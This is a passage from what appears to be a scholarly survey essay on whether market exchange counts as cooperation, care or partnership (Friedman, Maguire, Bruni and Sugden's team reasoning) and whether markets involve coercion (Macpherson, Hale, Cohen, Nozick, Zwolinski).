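This raises a difficult question about consistency for Friedman's side. Hussain points out that competitors don't usually intend to hurt each other. A tennis player only has to intend to return every ball, and her opponent's defeat is a side effect. The harm in a labour market is unintended in the same way as the help in the pencil chain. Anyone who says that the miner and the logger cooperate, because each unknowingly makes the other better off, should apparently also say that two job applicants who have never met are in conflict. Friedman could accept this and reply that the market contains far more cooperation than conflict. That may well be true, but the pencil story can't show it, because it includes only people who gain from one another.

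Hussain would keep most of the market but end competition for some goods, by providing health care to everyone or by giving a college place to every student who reaches a set standard. Some people would still miss out on jobs, but they would lose less. Trade under these rules could be part of what he regards as a partnership among citizens, who are supposed to share in one another's successes and failures in securing basic goods.

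### Whether an efficient trader can care

Barry Maguire accepts that nothing in the idea of exchange stops a kind manager from selling pencils partly because children need them, which might seem to answer Cohen. But in *Efficient Markets and Alienation* (2021), he argues that the behaviour that makes markets efficient does rule out this motive.

He starts from the claim that if you care about a person, and one of your options would make a significant difference to their needs, that fact moves you in itself and not just as a way of getting something else. He then considers a manager who behaves as the economic case for markets recommends. She pursues her firm's profit and responds to prices, without colluding with rivals or misleading customers about quality. She could show care in this work by having a caring motive alongside the profit motive, or the profit motive could itself be a way of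 caring.

Maguire denies that a seller can act from concern for others alongside profit, because a commitment to profit is exclusionary and leaves no room for other motives. If a cedar supplier sells wood to a struggling school at 5 when the market price is 6, he is being kind, but the efficiency argument depends on his letting the wood go wherever people will pay most for it. Maguire also denies that the seller can show concern for others through the pursuit of profit itself, because he thinks market motives are fetishistic. The supplier attends to the price, which isn't the school's need, even when that need raises the price.

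Maguire grants that the manager needn't be a bad person. She may follow the market's rules because she believes that they serve the common good, and if everyone knows this about everyone else, they can respect one another and even form a certain kind of community. So he would probably allow that such people cooperate in a worthwhile sense. But he thinks they still miss something important, like someone who walks across the Highlands without enjoying the view. He doesn't conclude that we should abolish markets, since nobody yet knows what would work better, but he thinks the loss would remain under market socialism.

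Maguire limits the argument to managers with a single-minded commitment to profit. It would not cover Akerlof's utility company, which went easy on its slower clerks, or a great many other real businesses. It is also unclear how much of the loss is due to markets. Maguire thinks caring for someone is at its best when they recognise it and you know that they do. A miner in Ceylon could hardly have that with a schoolchild in Ohio under any economic system, because they would still be 9,000 miles apart and the child would have thousands of other people to thank.

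## The view that a trade can be a joint act for mutual benefit

Friedman's traders cooperate without caring how the other side fares, which is what Cohen objects to. Both assume that a trader, as a trader, serves other people only as a means to his own ends. Bruni and Sugden (2008) deny this in *Fraternity*, arguing that traders can act as partners who intend each other's benefit. When the seller sells the good for 8, he can intend the buyer's gain of 2 as well as his own gain, and he gives up nothing by doing so.

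In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier called the perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone", a phrase that sums up the view Bruni and Sugden oppose. He meant a market without force or fraud, in which no trade affects outsiders. If people there take no interest in one another's good and pursue only private gain, they will still reach a result in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, so they don't need moral restraint. Gauthier didn't deny that real markets contain plenty of fraud and pollution. But Bruni and Sugden think that economists have accepted the general idea, and treat trading partners as normally indifferent to each other and blameless for it.

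Economists usually add that concern for someone is a preference, which people reveal by what they will give up for it. On this view, a mutually beneficial trade can't also be a social act with some moral worth, because neither trader gives up anything on balance and so neither has shown concern for the other.

### Smith's contemporary in Naples

Bruni and Sugden found an alternative in the work of Antonio Genovesi, who lectured on economics at the University of Naples about a decade before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. Genovesi agreed with Smith on a good deal, including that people who aim only at their own profit enrich the nation. He also thought it wrong to call a merchant dishonest for selling at the market price.

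They differed about what goes on between buyer and seller. Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a society can hold together because its members find it useful, as merchants do, "without any mutual love or affection". He saw an advantage in this. Just after the line about the butcher and the baker, he wrote that only a beggar chooses to depend mainly on other people's benevolence. A customer who pays can keep her self-respect, and a tradesman with a thousand customers doesn't depend on any one of them.

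Genovesi thought that people have a natural right to one another's help and a duty to help in return, and saw trade as one form of this help. At the end of his lectures he told his students that natural law commands us "to do our best to be useful to one another". He compared a society without trust to a heap of sand that collapses at the first knock. He often called this trust friendship, though he can't have meant close friendship. Bruni and Sugden prefer "fraternity", meaning the goodwill that members of a group can feel towards one another without being close.

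The argument in *Fraternity* depends on the difference between exchange and assistance. An exchange can help both sides whatever they think about it, but assistance has to be intended. This seems to be a problem for Genovesi, because people in a market need prices to learn how to be useful. Smith observed that coal miners earned more than other workers of similar skill because the work was unpleasant. Carpenters in Newcastle with only a general wish to be useful would hardly have known that Londoners needed coal more than cupboards, and too few of them would probably have become miners. Bruni and Sugden accept this, so they need an account in which people choose their occupations and customers for private reasons, yet still act jointly with those customers.

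### High and Low

They find one in the theory of team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?", and then does her part. A game from Sugden's (2014) *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* shows why the difference matters. Two people who can't communicate each choose High or Low.

| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
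|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
| You choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Almost everyone thinks that both players should obviously choose High, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the usual theory of rational choice, in which each player makes the best reply to what she expects the other to do. If you expect the other player to choose High, you should choose High and get 2 rather than 0. If you expect her to choose Low, you should choose Low and get 1 rather than 0. If you think she will choose High with probability *p*, High gets you 2*p* on average and Low gets you 1 − *p*, so High is better only if *p* is more than a third.

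The theory doesn't determine *p*. The other person is reasoning just as you are, so she will choose High only if she thinks it likely enough that you will, and that depends on what she thinks you expect of her. This reasoning doesn't rule out Low. If each player expects the other to choose Low, both will choose it, both will be right, and neither could have done better by changing only her own choice.

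If the other person is as rational as you are, you have no reason to believe that she picks at random while you work out what to do. So you can't justify choosing High by assuming that she is equally likely to choose either option, even though High would then yield 1 on average and Low 0.5.

Altruism doesn't help either. If each player cares about the total instead of her own share, matching on High is worth 4 to each of them, matching on Low is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Low is still the best reply to Low, so two altruists who reason individually have the same problem as two egoists. This is why Sugden insists that team reasoning is more than ordinary reasoning with altruistic preferences.

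A team reasoner compares the four combinations of choices that she and the other player could make. Both players do best if both choose High, so she concludes that they should. She then does her part by choosing High, trusting the other player to do the same. She avoids circular reasoning because she doesn't have to predict the other player's choice and react to it.

Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, argues that defenders of the theory have difficulty explaining where the trust comes from. If you have evidence that the other person will choose High, ordinary best-reply reasoning already tells you to choose High, and thinking as a team adds little. For team reasoning to be truly different, Roth argues, you must be able to rationally expect the other person to reason as part of a team without getting that expectation from evidence in the usual way. That is a strange sort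 of belief. The objection has less force in everyday trade, where people have a lot of experience of how others behave, but it is then harder to say what team reasoning adds.

Sugden relies on something like this everyday experience. He modifies the theory of the economist Michael Bacharach, who had developed team reasoning most fully. In Bacharach's theory, members of a team try to maximise a measure of the team's good, which may mean that some lose so that others can gain more. Members also do their part even if they doubt that the others will. Suppose two people get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if neither does, while a lone cooperator loses 1 and the other gains 2. If the team's good is the sum of the payoffs, a Bacharach team member cooperates even when she is nearly certain that the other won't, because a total of 1 is better than a total of 0.

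Sugden requires that each person gain, compared with what she could guarantee herself whatever the others did, and he doesn't ask anyone to cooperate without adequate assurance that the others will too. He also lets people follow existing practices that fall short of the best. Drivers who give way according to local custom can see themselves as cooperating, even though none of them could have worked out the custom from first principles and a traffic engineer might improve on it. In the game High-Low, two players do best if both choose High, get 1 each if both choose Low, and get 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing Low still counts as a mutually beneficial practice, since neither player could guarantee herself more than 0. Players who reason as a team will choose High when they are free to look for the best joint plan, but they may reasonably keep to Low if that is what everyone already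 does.

### At the baker's counter

Sugden describes an ordinary sale as a game of two moves. The baker can hand over the bread or not. If he does, the customer can pay or run. Paying leaves both of them 2 units better off. Running leaves the baker 1 unit worse off, and normally the customer too, because someone may catch her and the baker won't serve her again. Two self-interested people will complete this sale, and so will two team reasoners, so an observer couldn't tell which kind they were.

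They differ in what they think they are doing. In *Fraternity*, the customer in effect proposes a joint plan to the baker, in which he helps her by providing the bread she wants and she helps him by paying the money he wants. Once he agrees, each intends both to benefit. The customer didn't go to the shop to help the baker, and she was free to choose a cheaper one. The partnership begins with the contract, so this view is compatible with everything Friedman wrote about prices guiding people to the right trades.

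A sale across a counter meets Bratman's conditions for a shared intention fairly well. Those conditions require only that both parties intend the exchange. Bruni and Sugden also require each party to intend the other's gain from it. But the partnership they describe extends only as far as the contract, so it doesn't make partners of everyone in the pencil's supply chain.

The two ways of thinking lead to different conduct when one side has a chance to take advantage of the other. Suppose a carpenter is making a shelf to a customer's measurements and notices that she has measured the alcove wrongly. The contract allows him to make the shelf as ordered and take the money. A self-interested carpenter may speak up to protect his reputation, but he has no such reason if the customer is about to move abroad. A carpenter who thinks of the job as something he and the customer are doing together for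 their mutual benefit has a reason to speak up in either case.

Sugden gives a starker example. One person sends another 1 unit of money, which produces enough for both to end up 2 ahead. The second person could instead keep everything, ending up 5 ahead and leaving the first 1 behind. If she is self-interested, she will keep it all. A well-known theory by the economist Matthew Rabin implies that she wouldn't share out of gratitude either. In that theory, people return kindness, and an act is kind only if the person bears some loss in order to help. If the sender was sure that she would share, he expected to gain 2, so he wasn't being kind and she has no kindness to return. Oddly, the more confidently he trusts her, the less reason she has to reward his trust. Sugden avoids this result by treating the sending and sharing as a single joint action. She shares because that is her part in a plan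 that benefits them both.

This also explains why trustworthiness isn't just a matter of meeting others' expectations. A confidence trickster may fully expect his victim to hand over the money, but she gains nothing by it, so she has no part in a mutually beneficial plan.

Bruni and Sugden argue that the idea of trade as a partnership is useful even if the shopper and the baker mostly behave as economists already predict. They say many people see trade as a contest in which one side's gain must be the other's loss, and so miss opportunities to do better. These people are already trying to pursue their own interests, but the advice to look for trades that help both sides would be new to them.

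### Dividing the gain

Partners still have to agree on a price, and their interests conflict over it. It may be hard to think of someone as a partner just after trying to get every last penny out of her.

Harrison Frye defends a view close to Bruni and Sugden's in *The communal criticism of the market* (2023) and thinks haggling is compatible with community. If you need money and I need my lawn mowed, we can both gain from a deal, but first we have to negotiate it. Even the friendliest campers, he says, negotiate over who will set up the site and who will clean the pots. Maguire (2025), in *Exchange and solidarity*, replies that "negotiate" suggests each person is trying to get the job they like best. In a group whose members really cared about one another's needs, the person best at putting up tents would volunteer to do it, even if she would rather clean pots.

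Maguire's reply works well for tents, because campers can see who is good at what, but traders often lack that kind of information. In our sale, the buyer doesn't know that the good cost the seller 6, and the seller doesn't know that she values it at 10. Even two very considerate people would need some offers and refusals to find out whether a trade was worthwhile. Bluffing is the real strain on their partnership. If the seller pretends the good cost him 9 and the buyer pretends it is worth only 7 to her, they may give up and lose the whole gain of 4.

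Bruni and Sugden point out that markets need people to make trades that benefit both sides, but don't need each person to take as much of the benefit as possible. They suggest that traders settle quickly on whatever division seems most obviously fair, then look for more opportunities. They offer this advice only to people dealing with others who will do the same, since someone who followed it alone would often get the smaller share. The advice is also better where good trades are plentiful, because haggling over one leaves less time for others.

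Some early readers doubted that a struggling baker and a very rich financier could be partners in this sense. Bruni and Sugden answer that goodwill comes more easily between people of similar wealth, as it does between people of similar age or education, and that a decent society needs people who can be friendly across such differences. That is a fair answer about how the two regard each other, but the baker may still have got an unreasonable price.

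### Arthur and Betty

Many people worry more about paying for care than about paying for bread. Some economists have argued that low wages for carers are useful because only devoted people will accept them. The economist Julie Nelson objected that the idea of care as self-sacrifice has long served as a cover for exploiting women, and that people can work for love and money at the same time. She still wanted carers to have an inner desire to care, which wages would allow them to follow.

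Bruni and Sugden think even this is too demanding. They imagine an infirm widower with a good pension, who can stay in his own home only if someone visits regularly, and a single mother who needs an income. She is a capable and sympathetic carer, but she wouldn't do the work without pay. Each is useful to the other, both know it, and they treat each other with friendliness and respect. Bruni and Sugden see nothing inauthentic about this. In their view, if the widower complained that his carer also gained from the arrangement, he would be refusing to live with others as equals.

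Nelson (2009), in *A response to Bruni and Sugden*, says that her position is much closer to theirs than they had acknowledged, but that they neglect other important parts of social life. In her version of the story, Betty is Arthur's carer. After he has a stroke, he can no longer be friendly to her, check the quality of her work or write her cheques. Nelson asks whether the people now responsible for him and his money will go on providing for his care.

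In *Fraternity, intrinsic motivation and sacrifice*, Bruni and Sugden (2009) respond to Nelson and another critic, Gui. In a passage that Maguire quotes, they accept that real care sometimes takes place in relationships of dependency and say they never meant to exclude it. They maintain only that we should usually understand good relationships, even within families, in terms of reciprocity. They think dependency is sadly unavoidable at times but shouldn't be the model for the rest of social life. They concede to Gui that people sometimes give something up to start or maintain a cooperative relationship without being sure of a return. They consider such people cooperative rather than self-sacrificing, since they are trying to bring about something that benefits both sides.

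Their theory can deal with more of Nelson's case than this reply suggests. As long as someone pays Betty from Arthur's pension, she is still party to an agreement that was meant to benefit him. Nobody can easily tell if she cuts her visits short, so a purely self-interested carer would be tempted to, but a carer who thinks of herself as Arthur's partner has a reason not to. The theory can't explain why Betty might go on visiting Arthur after the money runs out, since she may then be acting from affection or duty but can hardly be acting for mutual benefit.

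### Three people who cannot trade

Maguire bases his main objection on that gap, but he accepts much of the view. He calls the idea of exchange as mutual assistance the most exciting development in this debate for a long time, and agrees that traders can be partners in Bruni and Sugden's sense. He even thinks such traders could meet Cohen's demand that serving others be more than a means to being served.

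But he points out that people can aim at mutual benefit without caring about each other. For example, the bosses of two employees at different companies might order them to spend an enjoyable afternoon together to improve relations between the firms. Each dislikes the other company, but needs the job and might be watched, so they work together to make sure both have a good time. They are engaged in a joint activity for mutual benefit, even though neither would do anything for the other without the orders.

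Maguire prefers an ideal he calls caring solidarity, in which people work together to meet one another's needs, each doing what they can. He contrasts it with exchange by describing three people. A can serve B, B can serve C, and C can serve A, but none of them can do anything for the person who serves them. For example, A could be a dentist with a leaking roof, B a baker with toothache, and C a roofer who wants bread, where none of them needs anything else. All three get what they need if each is willing to meet a need they can meet, but nobody gets any help if each will help only someone who can help in return.

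Money solves the practical problem. Suppose each service costs its provider 6, is worth 10 to its recipient, and sells for 8. The baker pays the dentist 8, the dentist pays the same 8 to the roofer, and the roofer spends it on bread. Each sale leaves both buyer and seller 2 better off, so everyone gains 4 in total and ends up with as much money as they started with.

Maguire knows this, but he thinks the money is "inessential" to the underlying facts. The dentist could fix the baker's tooth, and the baker needed it fixed, before any money changed hands. He regards the rule that every service must be paid for as an artificial constraint on who helps whom. He says that you and your dentist meet so that she can fix your teeth, and not also so that she can add to her holiday fund.

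The constraint matters most when somebody has nothing to sell. Suppose the roofer breaks his arm and none of the three has any savings. He can't earn, so he can't buy bread, so the baker can't pay the dentist. All work stops, though the dentist and the baker can still do theirs. If they followed Maguire's principle, the dentist would still treat the baker and the baker would still feed the roofer. The dentist would lose 6 and, for now, get nothing back. Maguire also worries about the opposite case, in which a rich person has valuable abilities but needs no more money. Solidarity would give that person a reason to work even when mutual benefit doesn't.

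Bruni and Sugden could reply that the three would have been wise to insure one another before they knew whose arm would break, since each would then have expected to gain. This is a good reply for broken arms, but a weaker one for someone who was never able to work and could not have paid into the fund. A society needs taxes or charity to support such people, and Bruni and Sugden's view allows both. Maguire doesn't deny that a market society can provide for them, but he objects that it must do so on a separate principle. In his ideal, the same principle would cover the roofer before and after the accident. He also fears that people will have less respect for those who depend on care, and for those who look after them, than for those who earn their living in the market.

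That is attractive, but Maguire hasn't shown how the dentist would find out that the baker's tooth is more urgent than a thousand others. He accepts that arguments about information and incentives support some use of markets, but replies that large firms and public bodies already do much of this work internally, without exchange. He mentions participatory economics, a scheme of decentralised planning, as the most promising alternative, and admits that we know little about how well the alternatives to markets would perform. His argument is strongest as a reason to surround markets with other arrangements. The three-person case alone doesn't show that we could do without markets.

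### Community among competitors

Bruni and Sugden describe a partnership between two people at a time, whereas critics who talk of community usually mean a whole society. Frye thinks markets allow community only in a thin sense. Althorpe (2025), in *Community through market competition*, argues that market relations themselves could foster a stronger form of community, in which people care, for its own sake, that others can carry out their own plans of life.

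People who want to help strangers don't know what strangers want. Althorpe admits that passers-by may not like the portraits he draws in the park. People can learn from prices what others are willing to pay for, so anyone who sincerely wants to be useful has a reason to follow prices and compete hard. He borrows from the political theorist Joseph Carens, who imagined an economy in which the state takes all income in tax and shares it out. People who wanted to contribute would still try to earn as much as possible before tax, because high earnings would show that they were doing something others valued.

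Althorpe proposes lowering the stakes of competition so that rivals needn't see one another as threats. The state would guarantee everyone enough to meet their fundamental interests, and would offer decent work outside the market to people who couldn't find it there. A restaurant owner whose business failed would be disappointed but not ruined. She could also reflect that competing with her had helped make the restaurant next door as good as it was. Althorpe compares this to friends playing basketball, who all try hard to win because a half-hearted game is no fun for anybody.

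This partly answers Hussain's worry about institutions that set people against each other, since Hussain objected mainly to rivalry over goods that people can't do without. It doesn't fully answer Maguire, who thinks that someone following prices can't know why they direct them to one service rather than another, and would have to abandon Arthur when his money ran out. Althorpe's guaranteed income would let Arthur pay, at least for ordinary needs. Another difficulty is that a caring competitor and a greedy one look much the same from outside. Althorpe relies on laws, schools and public debate to spread the understanding that people compete in order to serve one another. He claims only that such an economy is possible, and allows that money alone may well explain most of what people do in markets today.

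### Whether the market has a purpose

Some defenders of mutual assistance also say that mutual benefit is the purpose of markets. Bruni (2014), in *The telos of the market and Civil economy*, takes the word *telos* from Aristotle, who used it for the purpose of an activity, as health is the purpose of medicine. Traits that help people achieve an activity's purpose are virtues in that activity. If the market's purpose is mutual benefit, a good trader looks for deals that help both sides and can be trusted to carry them out. Bernacchio (2023), in *Self-Authorship through Mutual Benefit*, similarly treats intentionally pursuing a trading partner's well-being as a central value of business.

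Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition have mostly held the opposite view. Alasdair MacIntyre says that a brilliant chess player who cares only about winning and the fame and money it brings misses the kind of excellence that belongs to chess. By that standard, someone who bakes for money has a defective relation to baking. Elizabeth Anderson wrote in 1993 that each party to a market transaction sees the relation merely as a means to their own ends, and she describes market norms as impersonal and egoistic. Bruni replies that she and MacIntyre value doing things for their own sake so highly that they overlook reciprocity as a virtue. He doesn't say that everyone in a market has a duty to display market virtues. Someone who has them may or may not be a good person, as with a good soldier.

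One can also accept that markets have a purpose but deny that it is mutual benefit between the two sides of each trade. The sellers' cartel that charged 9.50 still left each buyer slightly better off, yet most people would say that such a cartel defeats the purpose of a market. It does if the purpose is to make the most of scarce resources, at least when the high price drives some buyers away. Bruni could answer that the sellers betrayed the spirit of partnership by taking nearly all the gain, but then he needs an idea of fair shares as well as mutual benefit.

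*The market antinomy* (Jütten, 2025) describes a disagreement among critical theorists about whether the modern market is a moral order. Axel Honneth holds that it is, while Jürgen Habermas and Joseph Heath hold that it isn't. Jütten treats the two positions as an antinomy, a pair of contradictory conclusions that each have arguments behind them. Bruni and Sugden's account of a single sale doesn't depend on which position is right, because a baker and a customer can intend each other's benefit whether or not the market as a whole has a moral purpose.

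### Whether traders think this way

Bruni and Sugden have shown that traders could think of themselves as partners. Sugden suggests that many do, but offers no survey or field study as evidence. Such evidence is hard to find because traders who think this way behave the same as egoists in most everyday sales. Team reasoning in general has been tested in coordination games, and Sugden reports that explanations in which players independently work out the best joint plan fit the results of some experiments well and others badly.

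The most relevant evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2023), in which people could choose whether to deal with each other and whether to cheat once they had. The principle it proposes requires people who enter a voluntary interaction to do what others normally expect of them there, as long as the others do the same. For example, nobody has to hail a taxi or stop for a passenger, but if people normally tip polite drivers, a passenger who accepts the ride and gets polite service ought to tip. The principle doesn't require anyone to enter for somebody else's sake. So people should be self-interested when they decide whether to deal, and more honest than self-interest requires afterwards.

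Isoni and colleagues found strong evidence of this difference between behaviour before and after entry. They had also expected that material incentives might encourage more honest dealing, but found no sign that incentives either encouraged or discouraged it. Their results fit Bruni and Sugden's account of traders who choose their partners out of self-interest and then treat them as partners. But the participants were in an experiment, not running businesses, and someone can follow a norm of honest dealing without thinking of the trade as something "we" are doing. For example, a passenger may tip because she wants the driver to benefit from the ride, or only because tipping is customary.

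## Is market cooperation free of coercion?

The principle that Isoni and colleagues tested covers people who enter an interaction voluntarily, such as a passenger who could have walked instead of hailing a taxi. Most of economists' arguments for trade have the same limit. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy notes in Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007) that the claim that exchange benefits both sides is plausible only for free exchange. Unlike a taxi, a job is something few people can do without.

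Friedman's phrase "cooperation without coercion" could mean that nobody commands the whole chain of people who make a pencil, that no one forces anybody in the chain to work, or that the rules of property and contract can be upheld without force. The evidence supports these claims to very different degrees, and Friedman rejected the last.

### Households that could do without trade

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, began with a society of independent households, "a collection of Robinson Crusoes". Each household makes goods with its own resources and trades some of them, because specialising lets everyone produce more. But it can always go back to producing only for itself, so it will trade only if it gains. Suppose a household can make 10 units of goods a week alone and gets 14 by trading. Its neighbours can't push it below 10, because it would stop trading with them. In a shorter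 essay with the same title, Friedman wrote that such a household can never be worse off for having the chance to trade.

He then added money and firms, which he saw as intermediaries between individuals. He argued that cooperation would still be entirely voluntary if enterprises were private, so that the people who ultimately make contracts are individuals, and if individuals were "effectively free to enter or not to enter into any particular exchange". He admitted that these conditions are far easier to state than to spell out in detail. They require a government that prevents violence and enforces contracts, and monopoly threatens them by leaving people without alternatives. When the conditions hold, shoppers and workers are protected from coercion by any one seller or employer because they can go to another.

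Friedman's discussion of the Hollywood blacklist shows that he took the word "effectively" seriously. From 1947 the film industry refused to hire about 150 writers it suspected of communist sympathies. A studio normally has every right to turn a writer away, and Friedman thought communism would destroy all our freedoms. Yet he called the blacklist "an unfree act" because the studios had colluded to prevent exchanges that other people wanted to make. He was pleased that greed had undermined it. One producer bought a script that the blacklisted Dalton Trumbo had written under a false name, and later said he owed his stockholders the best script he could get.

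Friedman thought people could coerce someone without violence or breach of contract by acting together to close off that person's alternatives. This idea of coercion is broader than the one many of his admirers hold, and it makes his argument easier to attack.

### Freedom to refuse every employer

The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson made the best-known attack in *Elegant Tombstones* (1968). He accepted Friedman's account of the households, but thought Friedman had then quietly weakened the condition that protected them. A household is safe because it has the "freedom not to enter into any exchange at all", but in the modern economy Friedman asks only that people be free to refuse any *particular* exchange. Macpherson thought capitalism is distinguished from trade between independent producers by a large group of people without enough capital to produce for themselves, rather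 than by money or firms. These people can turn down a particular employer but still have to look for one.

If a worker without land or savings refuses every employer, he gets nothing, instead of the 10 an independent household would get. If he needs 6 to live on, he will accept a job that pays 7. The job easily passes the benefit test, but an independent household would have refused it.

Macpherson is right that the household example doesn't show that wage labour is free of coercion, so Friedman has to rely on his separate point about competition between employers. Competition does give workers some protection. If a man's work is worth 15 and many firms want him, they will bid his pay up towards 15, even if he couldn't survive a month without a job. No single employer can then make him do very much, but he still needs to work for one of them.

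Friedman could reply that this need isn't a matter of freedom. He wrote that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has limited power and few alternatives but no problem of freedom, because freedom concerns relations among people. Crusoe must fish or starve, but nobody is coercing him. The independent household may not be much freer than the worker, either. If its farm yields 10 units in a good year and 5 in a bad one, and it needs 6 to live, it has to find someone to trade with in a bad year. Whether people have a real choice therefore depends less on owning land than on how well they can live if they refuse an offer. A surgeon with savings, for example, has a real choice without owning any land.

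Governments affect how well people can live, sometimes deliberately. Wakefield wanted a "sufficient price" for colonial land to stop newcomers, for some years, from producing for themselves instead of working for wages. In Friedman's argument, that alternative protects households.

In the same book, Friedman proposed a negative income tax, under which the government would pay people whose income fell below a certain level. In his illustration, someone with no income would receive $300 a year, which was far too little to live on even in 1962. He meant to relieve poverty, not to make work optional. But a payment large enough to live on would let people refuse every employer, which would restore the condition that Macpherson said Friedman had dropped. This is awkward for Friedman because the money would come from compulsory taxes.

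### What the law lets people withhold

The comparison with Crusoe has a weakness. Nobody will stop Crusoe from eating a coconut he finds on the beach. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923), the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale pointed out that although no law forbids a hungry person in a modern country to eat, property law forbids him to eat any food without its owner's consent. He may grow food, but not on land that belongs to someone else without permission. He can't make goods to sell without machinery, which also has an owner. Unless he already has some property, he must work for someone who does, and Hale concluded that the law coerces him into doing so.

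The state removes even peaceful trespassers. Hale thought any lawyer could therefore see that it does more than protect owners from force, though people often say that is all it does.

Hale applied the same reasoning to everyone else. A man who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts does so because the law won't let him eat them otherwise. Workers pressure employers by threatening to leave, which is why they earn more than the bare subsistence an owner would give a slave. Hale called this counter-coercion, and thought each person's income depended on how much trouble they could cause by withholding what they had.

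Suppose a worker adds 20 a day to a mill's income, and could scrape by on 4 without the job. The job creates a gain of 16, and if he and the owner split it equally, he earns 12. If a government grant or a family plot lets him live on 10 without the job, an equal split gives him 15. Both bargains benefit both sides, and neither involves open threats. But the law strongly influences which one the parties reach.

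The usual objection is that the mill owner makes an offer, whereas coercion requires a threat. Hale imagined a driver who asks a pedestrian for a thousand dollars and promises in return to steer round him. This sounds like an offer of help, but we call it a threat because the driver already has a duty not to run people over. Hale argued that if we have to know what people owe one another before we can identify a threat, we can't use the absence of threats to prove that they owe one another nothing more.

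Friedman would have accepted much of this. He described property rights as "complex social creations rather than self-evident propositions", and asked whether owning land entitles someone to stop aeroplanes from flying over it. He wanted the government to enforce the rules on people who wouldn't otherwise follow them, and he thought anarchy was not feasible "in a world of imperfect men". So neither Hale nor Friedman supports the idea that market cooperation needs no force behind its rules, but they disagree about whether to call the resulting bargains coercive.

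Hale used the word "coercion" without moral judgment, and said that to call an act coercive was "not by any means to condemn it". His usage is consistent, but if the man with the peanuts is coerced, the word no longer distinguishes him from a prisoner in a labour camp.

### Ten people and one key

Many workers stop working for others, often by opening a small business. This could be an objection to Macpherson, because a worker who could open a shop isn't forced to take a job. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), G. A. Cohen largely accepted this point about individuals. He noted that immigrants had arrived in Britain with very little and become shopkeepers, so many other workers could have done the same but didn't.

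Cohen then imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them can pick it up and leave, but the door will let only one person out. Each is free to leave as long as none of the others has, but they aren't free to leave together. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, and thought British workers were in much the same position. If a town has 1,000 workers and enough trade for 50 new shops, and only 30 workers want one, any one of the others could still open a shop. But if they all tried, most would fail.

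Cohen recognised that collective unfreedom is often harmless. If a hotel has 100 guests and a coach with 40 seats for an outing, but only 30 guests want to go, nobody has much to complain about. Wage labour may be like this to some extent, since plenty of people prefer a steady wage to the worries of running a shop. Cohen thought wage labour was more serious because the workers who remain have to put themselves under someone else's direction. Worker cooperatives would let them leave as a group, but as we saw, many of them can't afford the machines.

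This argument shows unfreedom more clearly than coercion, because nobody in it threatens the workers. But it also shows a mistake in reasoning from single exchanges to the whole economy, since each graphite miner might be able to find other work even if they couldn't all do so.

### Acting within one's rights

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can choose voluntarily even when their options are very poor. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how attractive each of the others is. The most attractive woman and man marry, then the next pair, and so on, until the last woman and man can only marry each other or stay single. Both would have preferred someone else, but everyone else had a right to marry as they pleased, so Nozick concluded that the last pair still marry voluntarily. He said the same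 of a worker who must take an unpleasant job or starve, provided that the people whose choices left him in that position acted voluntarily and within their rights.

The marriage example is convincing because nobody thinks that the last man is entitled to a more attractive wife. It is much less obvious that a starving man has no claim to any food. Nozick's reply therefore works only if the owners have a right to exclude him, which is what Hale and Cohen wanted him to show. Cohen added that, on this account, a criminal whose imprisonment is just isn't forced to stay in prison, because his jailers are acting within their rights. That seems wrong, since we would normally say that they force him to stay and are justified in doing so.

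Nozick did limit what owners may do. He thought a man who owns the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the others dried up by chance. Nozick expected that real markets would hardly ever reach this limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who defends markets by appeal to prior rights must either accept that a just system may leave some people to starve or admit that consequences also matter. His water hole example suggests that Nozick leaned somewhat towards the second option.

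Friedman can't easily use Nozick's reply. If limited options don't amount to coercion whenever others act within their rights, it is hard to explain why it was coercive for the studios to decline to hire Trumbo.

### How much the coercion matters

Hale's argument has recently become popular again among progressive legal scholars in the Law and Political Economy movement and among conservative critics of liberalism such as Sohrab Ahmari. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski replies to it in a 2026 paper in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, which he summarises in a post, *Are Markets Coercive?*. He points out that the state also forces people to keep their hands off one another's bodies, so by Hale's logic someone who won't donate a kidney is coercing the patient who will die without it.

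Zwolinski regards this as close to a refutation. Hale might have accepted it, since he didn't think coercion was always wrong. But it does show how uninformative the word is when used so broadly. Zwolinski thinks the libertarian definition is too narrow. If voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition, a libertarian can't appeal to coercion to explain why competition is better than monopoly, because neither involves any.

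Zwolinski proposes granting that property is coercive, in the sense that people backed by state power restrict what others can do, and then asking how much this matters in each case. It matters more when people have few alternatives, when the restriction affects something vital, and when power is in few hands. By these criteria, coercion is a serious problem in a company town but much less of one in a competitive market with a decent safety net. Zwolinski, who is sympathetic to markets, thinks this defends them better than claiming they involve no coercion. One reader of his post objected that a definition based on institutional power leaves out ordinary robbers. That seems right, though the definition could easily be widened.

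The economist Michael Munger, who calls himself a heretic from market orthodoxy on this point, holds a similar view. He thinks circumstances can be coercive, and that this coercion appears as unequal bargaining power. He calls truly voluntary exchanges "euvoluntary." But he titled his 2011 paper on the idea *Euvoluntary or Not, Exchange Is Just*. One reason to think so is that if a desperate man's best option is a bad job, banning the job leaves him with something worse. His weak bargaining position is a reason to improve his alternatives, which would help him more than a ban.

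A test that comes in degrees seems better than either definition, because it depends on facts that economists can try to measure.

### How far other employers protect workers

Friedman knew that his argument depended on competition. In a discussion published by the Fraser Institute, he said that capitalism does not guarantee human freedom, and that only competitive capitalism serves it. How much employers compete for workers therefore matters to his case.

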